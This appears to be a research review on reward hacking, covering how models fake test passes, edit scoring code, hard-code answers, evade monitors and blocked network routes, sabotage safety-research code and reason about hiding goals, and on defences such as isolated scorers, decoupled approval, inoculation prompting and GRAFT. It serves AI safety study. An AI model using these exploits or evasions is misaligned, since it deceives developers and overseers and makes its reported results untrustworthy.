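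Under the boundary rule, flattery exploits a human rater, while altering the checklist and altering the reward code both belong under scoring and training code. The cheating therefore changed class between flattery and the checklist, and the final step, to the reward code, stayed within one class. The researchers had arranged the environments so that each step was small, so the experiment is much weaker evidence that flattery alone would lead a model to rewrite its reward code.

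Cheating can also spread to new settings without changing class. Williams and colleagues tested a model in their booking environment after it had learned to leave out the risks when simulated users asked about harmful plans, and it consistently lied about the bookings. Both habits exploit human raters. Only some of their models carried a habit over to a new setting like this.

### From faked passes to sabotage

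In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied what else a model learns when it learns to cheat on coding tests. They gave a pretrained model documents describing three ways to get a faulty program past its tests, then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding environments that Anthropic had used in real training and knew to be exploitable.

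One of the tricks returns an object that counts as equal to any expected answer, so an intact evaluator accepts it. Another ends the test program early with a signal of success, and a third changes the program's report so that failures appear as passes. The last two interfere with the scoring program, so they go under scoring and training code.

Other misbehaviour increased at about the time the model learned to use the tricks, although nobody had trained it to misbehave in those ways. When the researchers asked it to work on code for safety research, including a tool for detecting reward hacks, it attempted sabotage 12 percent of the time. When they asked about its goals, it reasoned in about half of its responses about how to appear aligned while hiding other goals. It also cooperated with malicious users.

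Sabotaging a hack detector is a form of tampering with an evaluator, so it is some evidence that cheating spreads between classes. But helping a malicious user earned the model no score, and neither hypothesis predicts it. The model may have learned something broader, such as that it is the kind of system that breaks rules. In support of this, the model still hacked but showed much less of the other misbehaviour when researchers told it during training that hacking was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting.

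The researchers supplied the tricks and chose environments where those tricks would work, so the study is a poor guide to how often models learn to hack. It is a better guide to what models do after they learn to hack, since the researchers didn't supply the sabotage.

Another experiment tested whether mild cheating leads to worse cheating. The researchers used a language model to write 8,993 tasks, each explaining how the reward would be calculated and making clear that the possible hack was forbidden. In one task, a drone surveys a burnt warehouse and earns a point for every hot spot its camera finds. It could create hot spots with its welding torch, then delete the torch's entries from the flight log that a compliance program reads. Creating the hot spots crosses no boundary, because they are real and the count is correct, but deleting the log entries alters the scoring arrangement.

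Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on hacks that did only minor harm raised its rate of successful hacking from 28 to 78 percent on tasks where hacking required serious harm. Fine-tuning it only on tasks without oversight raised the rate from 23 to 50 percent on tasks where it had to evade oversight. The second increase is closer to a change of class, because evading oversight often means interfering with a record or a checker. However, the tasks all had the same structure, and the prompts spelled out what the scorer would and wouldn't check, which most real tasks don't do so fully. A model that has learned to find gaps in such prompts can easily find them in another prompt of the same kind.

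### From overriding a checker to hard-coding answers

Khalifa and colleagues tested more directly whether cheating spreads from one class to another. The hacks in their arithmetic game, Countdown-Code, all alter the scoring arrangement. After training in the game, three models wrote ordinary programs for HumanEval, a set of short coding problems. The researchers showed each model up to three tests per problem and hid the rest. An AI monitor then looked for hard-coded answers, which belong to the second class, automated-evaluator exploits.

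| Model | Hard-coded before any training | After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | – | 17% |

The percentages are shares of the programs that passed the visible tests. Qwen3-8B was at 3 percent after fine-tuning, so nearly all of its increase came from reinforcement learning.

Learning to cheat in an arithmetic game seems to have caused much of Qwen2.5-7B's hard-coding on HumanEval. In a further run, the researchers penalised hacking in the game, and the model's hard-coding rate fell from 38 to as low as 15 percent. Weeks of practice on the game might make any model a worse programmer and more inclined to fake an answer, whether or not it had cheated, but the drop counts against this as the full explanation. The exact rates are less certain because the monitor's agreement with human labels ranged from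 moderate to substantial.

Inside the game, though, the models behaved as if they had learned separate tricks. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen worked examples of cheating, overrode the checker in practically every hack. Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target number to one it could reach. Both models could have used either method. A model aiming only for a high score would have no reason to use both if one worked every time, so this doesn't rule out a general aim. For the same reason, a model's usual exploit is weak evidence of what it would do if that exploit stopped working.

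### Tricks that pass between agents

A model can also learn a trick from another model's work. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues trained four open-weight models in much the same way as MacDiarmid and colleagues, with documents about the same three tricks. Each model came to rely mainly on one of the three. The two Qwen models also hard-coded test answers during the same training, but each kind of cheating earned reward, so the models could have learned each separately.

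The researchers then used two of the trained models as sources. They gave a new agent three, five or ten passing programs that one source had written for other tasks, to use as references. The table shows the percentage of the new agent's programs with a confirmed hack, meaning that the program used one of the three tricks, passed the exploitable test and failed a secure one.

| New agent | Source that alters the test report, 3 examples | Same source, 10 examples | Source that ends the test early, 10 examples |
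|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2% | 40.9% | 15.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Most of the open-weight models the researchers tested stayed near zero. Some may not have been capable enough to follow the trick and copy it, but that can't explain the result for GPT-5.5, which is strong at programming.

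Hu and colleagues suggest that the altered report spread more readily because its code looks like ordinary test set-up that a programmer would reuse, while a bare command to quit looks out of place. If so, many of the new agents may have copied the file without any tendency to cheat, and the spread of one trick in this way doesn't show that it leads to others. The source agents were more flexible. They had learned to hack by writing code, but when the researchers asked them for plans in plain language, they wrote hacks into the plans and other agents carried them out.

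The hacks can also outlast the agent that introduced them. Suppose each agent in a chain sees k programs from the one before, and a small share x of those programs are hacks. The chance that an agent sees one hack is about kx. If it then hacks with probability θ, and otherwise solves the task honestly with probability u, the share of hacks among its passing programs is about

(kθ/u)x.

Hacking therefore spreads when kθ is greater than u and fades when it is smaller. With five examples and θ = 0.1, kθ is 0.5. Each handover then shrinks the share of hacks by more than a third on tasks that agents solve 80 percent of the time, and doubles it on tasks they solve 25 percent of the time. In the experiments, honest solutions diluted the hacks across the full set of tasks, but on hard tasks hacking continued in several chains after the source had left. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the early exits became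 more common along the chain, and the reasons given for them in the code became more persuasive.

### When developers close a route

Researchers built or chose the environments in all these experiments because a hack would work in them. Commercial training runs are less controlled, but nobody designed them to produce a particular experimental result. The technical report on Qwen3-Coder-Next, a coding model from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes what happened when the team tried to stop agents from copying known bug fixes during reinforcement learning (Qwen, 2026).

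The team started with the standard protection, which removes the links and labels that lead from a project's files to later versions. Later in training, agents found new ways to reach the fixes. Some reconnected the project to GitHub, the site that hosts it, and others downloaded its history with different tools. Agents need the network to install software and read documentation, so the team left it on and blocked any command that combined a project's web address with a tool for fetching data, and told the agent why. The team inspected the agents' records by hand and found that the block had effectively ended the hacking. As training continued, the average attempt grew from 50 turns to 130.

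Agents could have found each new route by trial and error because training was still under way, even though the routes suggest a general aim. All of the routes led to the same copied fix, which makes them automated-evaluator exploits. After closing the last route, the team reported no move to another class, such as editing the tests. Manual inspection could have missed a rare exploit, but a model determined to get the score by any means should have produced exploits more often than that. On this evidence, closing one route properly can be enough, although the team needed two attempts.

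When OpenAI's agents were stuck on ExploitGym, they tried several plans for defeating the scorer within a few days, which is more like the behavior of the robot with the general aim. They were being tested at the time, so training can't have taught them each plan in turn.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that pursues the score and a model that pursues the task behave identically as long as the grader rewards good work. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what models believed the grader preferred, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour follows such beliefs. They fine-tuned two copies of each model on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. One copy's documents described a grader that preferred, say, double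 quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leadership preferred single ones, and the other copy's documents reversed the preferences. If the first copy then used double quotation marks more than the second, the model was following the grader's preference over the leadership's.

The documents had to describe two parties with conflicting preferences, because in early trials that described only one party's preference, models assumed that everyone else shared it. The researchers also tested the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right party, but on three of the four tests, the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader.

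They then applied the method to four stages of the reinforcement learning run behind OpenAI's o3, using versions without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the models sided with the grader more as training went on. Their preferences between users, leadership and European law changed comparatively little.

In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then complete a task it could finish only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise. In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference to the grader's.

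| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model broke its promise about as often after reading documents saying the grader rewarded finishing the task as it did before reading any, so the documents did not cause the dishonesty. The model kept its promise when it thought the grader rewarded honesty, and mostly broke it otherwise. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, showed a similar pattern.

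The most relevant results on spread come from two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until they learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues measured how far each model's way of building lists in code followed the grader's supposed preference when set against another party's, averaged over three other parties. The gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that had learned to hack, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The invented documents didn't mention editing tests, so a narrow trick for test files can't easily explain the increase.

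This is good evidence that practice at tampering can teach a model to take its grader's preferences into account, but weaker evidence that the model would cross a second boundary, because writing lists the way a grader prefers isn't cheating. The models' internal workings suggest something similar. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represents more and less hackable environments differently, and that the difference grew during training. Steering the model away from its representation of the grader lowered its training reward.

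The o3 result comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat it by comparing versions of Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning, but didn't find the effect. That may be a real difference between the models. Olmo 3 also made little or no use of the naming shortcut in the train puzzles. But Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a null result on a new model could come from a poor set-up.

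### Why varied training might favour a general aim

*Physics of RL*, an essay that models the process mathematically, offers one reason why o3 might develop a general aim when other models don't. It divides a model's attempts into those where the model reasons about what the grader will reward and those where it relies on skills specific to the task. Training makes the kind that earns more reward more common. Suppose the model reasons about the grader in one attempt in a hundred, and those attempts succeed 60 percent of the time while the others succeed 50 percent. If each round of training multiplies the odds of reasoning about the grader by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, such attempts will be in the majority after about 25 rounds.

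Reasoning about the grader may never become common, because the task-specific skills improve too. If those skills reach 60 percent after ten rounds, reasoning about the grader loses its advantage while it is still rare. A skill for fixing one kind of bug may be useless elsewhere, but the habit of asking what the grader checks could help in every environment, so the model gets more practice at it. In the essay's simulations, a greater variety of environments could make up for a lower starting rate of reasoning about the grader.

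The essay describes some of its assumptions as unrealistic, such as the assumption that getting better at a task doesn't help a model that is also thinking about the grader. Its conclusion also requires that thinking about the grader gives an advantage on average and carries over between environments at least as well as ordinary skills do. One commenter points out that arithmetic also carries over well and has nothing to do with reward. Varied training might therefore favour honest general skills just as much.

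Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at several organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, gives a more formal account. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers checked it against several models and training methods. It also predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

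That prediction would fit the contrast between Khalifa and colleagues' models, which each stuck to one trick inside a single game, and o3, which became more responsive to its grader over a large commercial run. But the same small models began hard-coding answers outside the game, which the prediction alone doesn't explain. They also differ from o3 in many ways besides the variety of their training. A proper test would train copies of one model for the same length of time on different numbers of environments, then score each copy with a kind of scorer absent from its training.

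## Does each class need its own defence?

Some defences, such as a better timer or a locked score file, strengthen one part of the scoring system. Others change how a model learns so that it has less reason to cheat anywhere. But the theory of reward tampering suggests that removing the motive for one exploit can leave the motive for another intact, so developers may still need to know which boundary a model is likely to cross.

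### Freezing the reward function

Everitt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of tampering. An agent can change the reward function, the program that turns information about the world into a number, or it can change the information that reaches the program.

Write R(S; θ) for the reward that a program with settings θ gives to a state of the world S, and θₜ for the settings at time t. At time k, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent tries to maximise its future reward up to the end of the task, at time m:

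R(Sₖ₊₁; θₖ₊₁) + R(Sₖ₊₂; θₖ₊₂) + … + R(Sₘ; θₘ).

An agent that can edit the program can raise this sum by changing the later settings, without improving any of the states. Everitt and colleagues credit Schmidhuber with a remedy, which is to make the agent judge every predicted state by the settings it has now:

R(Sₖ₊₁; θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; θₖ) + … + R(Sₘ; θₖ).

The agent can't influence θₖ because θₖ is set before the agent acts. It can still change θₖ₊₁ and later values, but they no longer appear in the sum, so it gains nothing by editing them.

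Suppose the office robot can clean seven messes tonight at a point each, and has found a way to edit the program to award 100 points each. An ordinary agent compares 7 points with 700 and edits the program. The redesigned agent predicts seven clean patches whether or not it edits the program. It scores both outcomes with the unedited program, so each gets 7 points.

This reasoning fails for inputs because the program never receives the state itself. It receives an observation, which depends on the state and on how the sensors relate to it. If φₜ stands for that relation at time t, each term in the sum is really

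R(O(Sₜ; φₜ); θₖ).

The settings θₖ are frozen but φₜ is not, and the robot can change φₜ by taping a picture of a clean floor over its lens. The robot correctly predicts that tonight's program will output the maximum score when given that picture.

Everitt and colleagues suggest two remedies for false inputs. The first is a reward that depends on the whole record of what the agent did and observed, which would include the taping. Such a reward exists for any task that some fixed course of action reliably completes, but it may only check that the agent followed that course, which the designers could have programmed directly. The second is a reward that depends on the agent's estimate of the state of the world. A robot that has taped over its lens can still estimate that the floor is dirty. But the designers then need a program that interprets the estimate correctly, or the agent may find estimates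 that the program misinterprets.

Freezing the program can also make an agent resist correction. In one of the paper's examples, the designers want diamonds, but the program rewards rocks until the agent visits a user who corrects the program. An agent that accounts for future changes to its program avoids the user and collects rocks, because after the correction it would pursue diamonds instead. An agent that ignores such changes when it plans has no reason to avoid the user, and ends up collecting diamonds.

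These arguments concern what an ideal agent has reason to do, and they don't match the boundary classes exactly. If the robot rewires its camera to send yesterday's picture, Everitt and colleagues would call that input tampering, but it falls under scoring and training code by the boundary rule. So a frozen reward function would remove the motive for only some of the exploits in that class.

### Asking about one action and taking another

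*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that needs only a small change to ordinary reinforcement learning. At each step, the agent independently draws two actions from its policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor to rate the other by its overall consequences, and training uses only that rating.

Suppose an agent can either work, which the supervisor rates 1, or tamper, which the supervisor rates 0. Tampering adds 10 to the agent's next rating. The agent currently chooses each action half the time.

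| Action rated | Rating when the agent also takes that action | Average rating when it draws the two separately |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 6 |
| Tamper | 10 | 5 |

In the last column, the agent tampers on half the steps whichever action it asks about, so both ratings rise by 5 on average. Work is still rated one point higher, and training makes work more common.

The general proof is short. Let δ(k) be the honest rating of the action k that the agent asks about, and let c be the amount that tampering adds. Training moves the policy by (δ(k) + c) times ∇log π(k), the direction that makes k more likely. Because the agent drew k independently of the action that caused c, the average contribution of c is

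(average of c) × (average of ∇log π(k)).

The average of ∇log π(k) is always zero because the probabilities of all actions add up to one. Tampering therefore has no effect, on average, on what the agent learns.

The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the rating of every action. Uesato and colleagues say this assumption is too strong for many real settings. An agent that persuaded its supervisor that tampering was a good idea would raise only the rating of tampering, and training would then reinforce tampering.

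The method was tested in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. Pairs of movable blocks store the feedback as the distance between them, so the agent can change the feedback it receives by pushing a block. Each return below is the average true reward, and the ranges cover two learning algorithms.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
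| Ordinary rewards, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18–26% | 9.5–13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6–12% | 11.9–13.7 |
| Rewards the agent could not touch | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row suggests that about 6 percent of episodes involve accidental knocks, so the better of the two decoupled agents did as well as could be expected. But most of the improvement came from training on approval. Agents trained this way look only one step ahead, so they have no reason to seek out a block, and they tampered only when they met one on the way to the apples. Separating the two actions removed most of the remaining tampering.

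The approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, which made it a nearly perfect supervisor. A real supervisor would have to judge actions the agent never takes, and could judge them wrongly. Decoupled approval therefore protects accurate feedback from being corrupted before it reaches the agent, but it doesn't help when the agent's work has misled the rater.

The detector did well until an agent trained against it. It caught every tampering episode by a separate agent. The agent trained against it lost reward whenever the detector fired, and learned to shift the two blocks alternately, a little at a time. That agent tampered without stopping the episode 46 percent of the time. Because the penalty made the detector part of the scoring, the agent had another automated evaluator to exploit.

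### Locking one boundary at a time

Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, tested directly whether a defence against one class also works against another. An agent had to improve a machine-learning program for judging credit risk, classifying images or detecting the sentiment of a sentence. The agent's folder contained the scoring program and the held-out data, including the correct answers. Editing the scoring program is a scoring-code exploit, while training on the held-out data exploits an automated evaluator that still works as built.

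One defence calculated the score with a clean copy of the scoring program, kept outside the folder. Another refused any attempt to read the held-out data during training. A scripted attacker tried both exploits 120 times under each arrangement with each of two models, and the results were the same for both models:

| Defence | Successful edits to the scorer | Successful use of held-out data |
|---|---|---|
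| None | 100% | 100% |
| Clean scorer | 0% | 100% |
| Held-out data blocked | 100% | 0% |
| Both | 0% | 0% |

Atinafu and Cohen conclude that the two exploits behave like independent failures. This is less surprising than it looks from the figures, because they designed each defence to stop one of the two attacks, and the clean scorer by definition replaces the agent's reported score. But the result does show that securing the scorer isn't enough to secure a benchmark.

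Agents without a script behaved differently. When Atinafu and Cohen asked them only to improve the score, they edited the scoring program in half of the episodes. The logs show no attempts to read the held-out data, but the logging can miss reads made by a separate program. The figure of one half also combines two agent designs, so it would be the same if one design always edited the scoring program and the other never did. Both models were small and old by current standards, so the rates may be a poor guide to how today's agents behave.

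With agents that did nothing, the two defences together added about 2 percent to the median running time. With agents that worked on the task, setups that included the clean scorer added 25 to 31 percent, because those agents ran the evaluation more often and each run needed extra checks. Blocking the data added only a few percent. That difference could tempt a developer to block only the data, which would have left these agents free to edit the scorer.

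Larger benchmarks have the same problem, though in a less clear-cut form. Wang and colleagues ran their auditing program, BenchJack, on ten popular agent benchmarks and found 219 flaws. On nine of the ten, it produced exploits that earned nearly perfect scores without solving any tasks. The number of flaws was a poor guide to the danger, because most flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. Failures to separate the agent from the evaluator were relatively few but usually exposed every task.

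An AI coding agent then patched each benchmark, and BenchJack attacked it again. Almost all the original exploits stopped working, but BenchJack found new ones, and only four of the patches cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. After three rounds of attack and repair, fewer than 10 percent of the tasks in each of those four benchmarks were exploitable, and WebArena and OSWorld had none. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable after their first patch.

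Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the benchmarks' original designs. The benchmarks that could be repaired kept the agent's environment well apart from the evaluator, scored by fixed rules and accepted results only in a strict format. In the others, the agent and the evaluator might share a running process, and patching the code cannot separate them. This explanation is plausible, but the audit also found poor isolation in SWE-bench Pro, one of the four that improved. A result of zero means only that BenchJack found no further exploit. Others may remain, as in an earlier GPU programming example, where a kernel check survived three new attacks but failed against a different model.

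### The main defence for each class

The table sets out the most obvious defence for each class, with evidence from the cases already described.

| Class | Main defence | Evidence | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Redundant sensors | An oscilloscope exposed the circuit that was picking up radio waves | An agent can falsify all the readings together |
| Simulators | Varied simulators | More randomness in a learned model of Doom raised the agent's score in the actual game from 193 to 1,092 | Too much variation makes the task too hard to learn, and every version may share an error |
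| Automated evaluators | Held-out tests | Hiding the tests brought successful hacks on ImpossibleBench close to zero | Honest performance also fell, and copied answers still pass |
| Human raters | Help for the rater | White lines that showed depth stopped the robot claw from fooling its viewers | The helper has to know what the rater is missing |
| Scoring and training code | Isolated scoring | A clean scorer defeated every scripted edit in Atinafu and Cohen's tests | An agent can still read the answers, and a capable one may break out |

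The evidence is much stronger for the defences of programs than for the others. Researchers can run the same coding tasks with and without hidden tests, but the white lines are a repair to one experiment. For harder judgements, Uesato and colleagues mention but do not test two ideas for helping raters: amplification, in which the agent being trained assists the supervisor, and debate, in which the task is structured to make the supervisor's job easier.

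Redundant sensors help only if fooling one doesn't also fool the rest. In the fake successes that Roger and colleagues most wanted to catch, all the sensors were fooled.

The classes and defences don't match one to one, either. Automated evaluators need at least two defences, because a held-out test catches a hard-coded answer but passes a correct answer that the agent has copied. Preventing copying requires restricting file and network access, which also keeps the agent away from the scoring code. So a developer who isolates an agent properly has dealt with much of one class and part of another. None of the five defences would have helped with the CoastRunners boat, where the designers needed a different score.

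### Giving permission to cheat

Training on one exploit may make a model more likely to use others, as the spread of reward hacking from Countdown-Code to hard-coded answers suggests. If so, a defence that acts on the model could cover several classes at once. The simplest such defence is to tell the model not to cheat, but this did little to stop o3 in METR's test. With inoculation prompting, developers instead permit the exploit during training and withdraw the permission before the model goes into use.

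*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes the idea as tying the bad behaviour to an unusual prompt, which keeps the behaviour out of ordinary use. A model that fakes a test result with permission is following instructions, so doing this need not teach it to break rules elsewhere.

In MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment at Anthropic, inoculation cut sabotage and other misbehaviour by about 75 to 90 percent, even though hacking rates stayed above 99 percent. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) likewise found that inoculated models scored about the same on tests of misbehaviour as models that never learned to hack. In the same paper, a model trained on synthetic documents saying that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour came to profess this belief and held to it in debates, but the misbehaviour still spread. Inoculation seems to work only when the permission to cheat is present as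 the model cheats.

The protection also depends on the prompts a model is given later. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on examples of bad behaviour with inoculating prompts, then tested them under many other prompts. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that fitted Adolf Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the trained models gave their name as Hitler in 31 percent of answers. With the training prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", seven of ten models did so at most 1 percent of the time when tested without a system prompt. But when the researchers restored the training prompt, the rate was close to 100 percent, and models often called themselves Hitler even when instructed never to adopt unexpected characters.

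With a different inoculating prompt, the persona appeared only under very similar wording, so the size of the problem varies a great deal. The problem also shrinks when a model learns from its own outputs, as it does in reinforcement learning. In an experiment with deliberately wrong trivia answers, the original inoculating prompt brought out misbehaviour in 11.6 percent of GPT-4.1's answers after training on its own outputs, compared with 21.6 percent after training on another model's. Training on its own outputs also removed the effect of similar and opposite prompts. DeepSeek-V3.1 benefited in the same way, but Qwen3-32B did not.

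Dubiński and colleagues measured broad misbehaviour, not reward hacking, and most of their training was supervised, but the triggers could still matter for coding agents. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) inoculated models with an invented word for a quarantined setting, then tested them without the word. The misalignment score was 0.21 under an ordinary prompt, 0.38 when the prompt mentioned a sandbox and 0.43 when it mentioned a simulation. Agents often work in sandboxes, and the Claude models that broke into outside systems in 2026 had been told they were in a simulation.

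### Confining what a model learns from cheating

Developers often have a monitor that recognises some exploits. Taking reward away from the attempts it flags, though the natural way to use it, repeats the mistake of the tampering detector. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. A small model answered questions such as what colour a banana is, and a faulty reward gave extra credit for saying "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed". The monitor recognised all of these words except "indeed". When trained with a penalty on flagged answers, the model learned to say "indeed" consistently.

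Their alternative, GRAFT, uses the monitor to decide where in the model learning takes place. It works in five steps:

1. Developers freeze the original model and add two equal sets of new parameters, a "retain" set and a "forget" set.
2. The model attempts each task with both sets switched on, and the monitor checks the attempt.
3. If the monitor flags nothing, training updates both sets. If it flags an exploit, training updates only the forget set, with double strength to keep the overall pressure the same.
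4. In between, the model practises on other tasks with only the retain set switched on, so that it learns to work that way.
5. After training, the developers delete the forget set.

Because the monitor never changes the reward, the model gains nothing by evading it.

Ward and colleagues tested GRAFT on Qwen3-8B in Countdown-Code, an arithmetic game in which a model can rewrite the test. The model had already learned to cheat a little from worked examples. It could replace the test with one that always passes, delete the rule that each number must be used once, or substitute an easier problem. Of these cheats, the monitor detected only the replaced tests.

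| Training | Attempts that hack |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7% |
| Penalty for flagged hacks | about 26% |
| GRAFT, but ignoring the monitor | about 22% |
| GRAFT | 1.6% |

The penalised model deleted the rule about the numbers and never replaced a test, so a developer who could see only replaced tests would have judged it free of hacks and probably preferred it to the others. Before the deletion, the GRAFT model replaced tests in up to 38 percent of attempts. It had no incentive to try anything else, which may be why the other hacks never developed. On a version of the game where cheating was impossible, it solved about 16 percentage points more problems than it had before training.

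Inoculation prompting reduced hacking in this experiment but didn't eliminate it. When Ward and colleagues made cheating possible on only half of the problems, inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT and needed no monitor during training. That setup may be closer to ordinary training, where many tasks have no easy exploit.

All three hacks alter the scoring arrangement, so the table can't show whether GRAFT works across classes. A test of the trained models on programming problems from the website LeetCode gives some evidence. There, a model could hard-code the visible answers, an automated-evaluator exploit that isn't possible in Countdown-Code. With the forget set in place, the GRAFT model hard-coded 31 percent of the time. Deleting the set lowered this to 8 percent, about the rate before training. The penalised model did so 29 percent of the time and the inoculated one 23 percent, though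 both figures varied widely between training runs.

So the forget set seems to have absorbed some tendency to hard-code from rewriting tests. But the separate practice in step 4 had also used LeetCode problems, and a model trained on that practice alone hard-coded just as rarely and solved more of the problems. The tendency also depended on the format. In four of five further versions with different prompts, the forget set caused hardly any extra hacking, and deleting it only made the model worse at programming.

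GRAFT can fail in other ways. If the model comes to cheat on every attempt, it has no honest attempts to learn from. It may also store useful skills in the forget set, and these are lost when the set is deleted. And if the exploits the monitor recognises have nothing in common with those it misses, deleting what the model learned from the first won't remove the second. Ward and colleagues also chose settings where penalties were known to fail and used monitors with simple blind spots, so the comparison favours GRAFT. GRAFT often did worse on the intended task than the penalty did.

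Training against an AI judge carries the same risk as training against a simpler monitor. Ward and colleagues did not use AI judges as monitors in their reinforcement learning experiments, but they cite earlier work in which models trained against such judges learned to cheat too subtly for the judge to notice, or tricked the judge by impersonating it.

### How far one kind can replace the other

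Defences that act on the model are a poor substitute for a sound measurement. The inoculated models in Anthropic's experiment behaved better elsewhere, but their test results were still worthless and would have misled anyone who used them to compare models. A benchmark exists to produce a score, so developers have to protect its boundaries directly.

Some exploits also don't come from a general tendency to cheat, so such a defence would have nothing to remove. Sims's twitching swimmers had no such tendency, and the GPU program that left an old answer in memory may have been an accident. GRAFT needs a monitor that detects at least some of the exploits, and inoculation needs developers who can describe roughly what they are permitting. Neither helps with a simulator fault that nobody has noticed, but more accurate physics or a trial in the real setting would.

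Boundary defences have limits. Everitt and colleagues doubt that isolating the reward process will keep working as agents become more capable, because they may find a way around most defences. OpenAI's agents on ExploitGym reached one another and the internet through a store for software packages, although each ran in its own sandbox. Closing a boundary also does nothing about what a model has already learned from crossing it, which inoculation and GRAFT address.

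On present evidence, the two kinds of defence can replace each other only within narrow limits. GRAFT protected a model against exploits its monitor couldn't recognise, which no patch for a known exploit can do, but those exploits closely resembled ones the monitor could recognise. The evidence that GRAFT works across classes comes from one pair of coding tasks. Isolating the scorer works against a whole class, whatever the model has learned, so it seems the better place to start. For training runs, where a missed exploit can change the model itself, it makes sense to add a defence like GRAFT.

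Monitors can serve both purposes if developers keep some of them out of the reward. Uesato and colleagues suggest using a tampering detector only to decide whether to release a finished model, so that no model earns reward by evading it. This is less safe if developers retrain the model each time it fails and release the first version that passes, because that process also selects for evasion, though more slowly.

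## Which classes grow more common as models become more capable?

More capable models may differ from earlier ones in how often they cheat, which boundaries they cross, and how much harm each crossing does, and these can change independently. For example, a new model might cheat half as often as the old one but break into the scorer instead of hard-coding answers as the old one did. Most published rates measure only how often models cheat, so they don't show which classes are becoming more common.

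### Opportunity, discovery and use

An exploit happens only if the setup offers one, the model finds it, and the model uses it. For a single class, the share of runs that contain an exploit is therefore

f = o × d × u.

Here o is the share of runs in which an exploit of that class is available, d is the chance that the model finds an available exploit, and u is the chance that it uses one it has found.

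Greater capability mainly raises d. It could lower or raise u, because a more capable model needs a shortcut less on any given task, but developers tend to give it harder tasks. Training and instructions also affect u. Developers control o through which tasks they choose and how carefully they score them, though o also grows when they give a better model more tools. The formula suits language model agents better than Sims's creatures, because the creatures found and adopted exploits in a single process of trial and error.

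Suppose a company replaces an older coding model with a newer one that is better at finding exploits but half as willing to use them. The company has also hidden most of its tests, but the scoring code is as easy to reach as before. With invented numbers, the result might be:

| Model and class | Available (o) | Found (d) | Used (u) | Exploits per 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, automated evaluator | 40% | 50% | 20% | 40 |
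| Older, scoring code | 10% | 5% | 20% | 1 |
| Newer, automated evaluator | 10% | 90% | 10% | 9 |
| Newer, scoring code | 10% | 60% | 10% | 6 |

Exploits fall from 41 to 15 per thousand runs, but tampering with the scoring code rises from 1 to 6 per thousand, or from 2 to 40 percent of exploits. If a hard-coded answer does one unit of harm and a case of tampering does twenty, total harm more than doubles, from 60 units to 129. Someone who saw only the overall rate would think the problem had shrunk by almost two-thirds.

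Nobody has measured all three factors for every class, but some studies hold one or two of them constant, which makes the effects of the others easier to see.

### Thirteen models on the same tasks

The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* is the most useful of these studies because it gave 13 models the same tasks with the same shortcuts. Each task involves processing data, searching logs, speeding up a program or reconstructing a damaged dataset. Agents could run commands and edit files but had no internet access, and their instructions did not mention evaluation or oversight. The table gives each model's exploit rate on the standard tasks and on harder versions, along with its main kinds of exploit.

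| Model | Standard | Harder | Main kinds of exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.6% | 3.4% | Leakage |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% | Leakage |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8% | 3.6% | Leakage |
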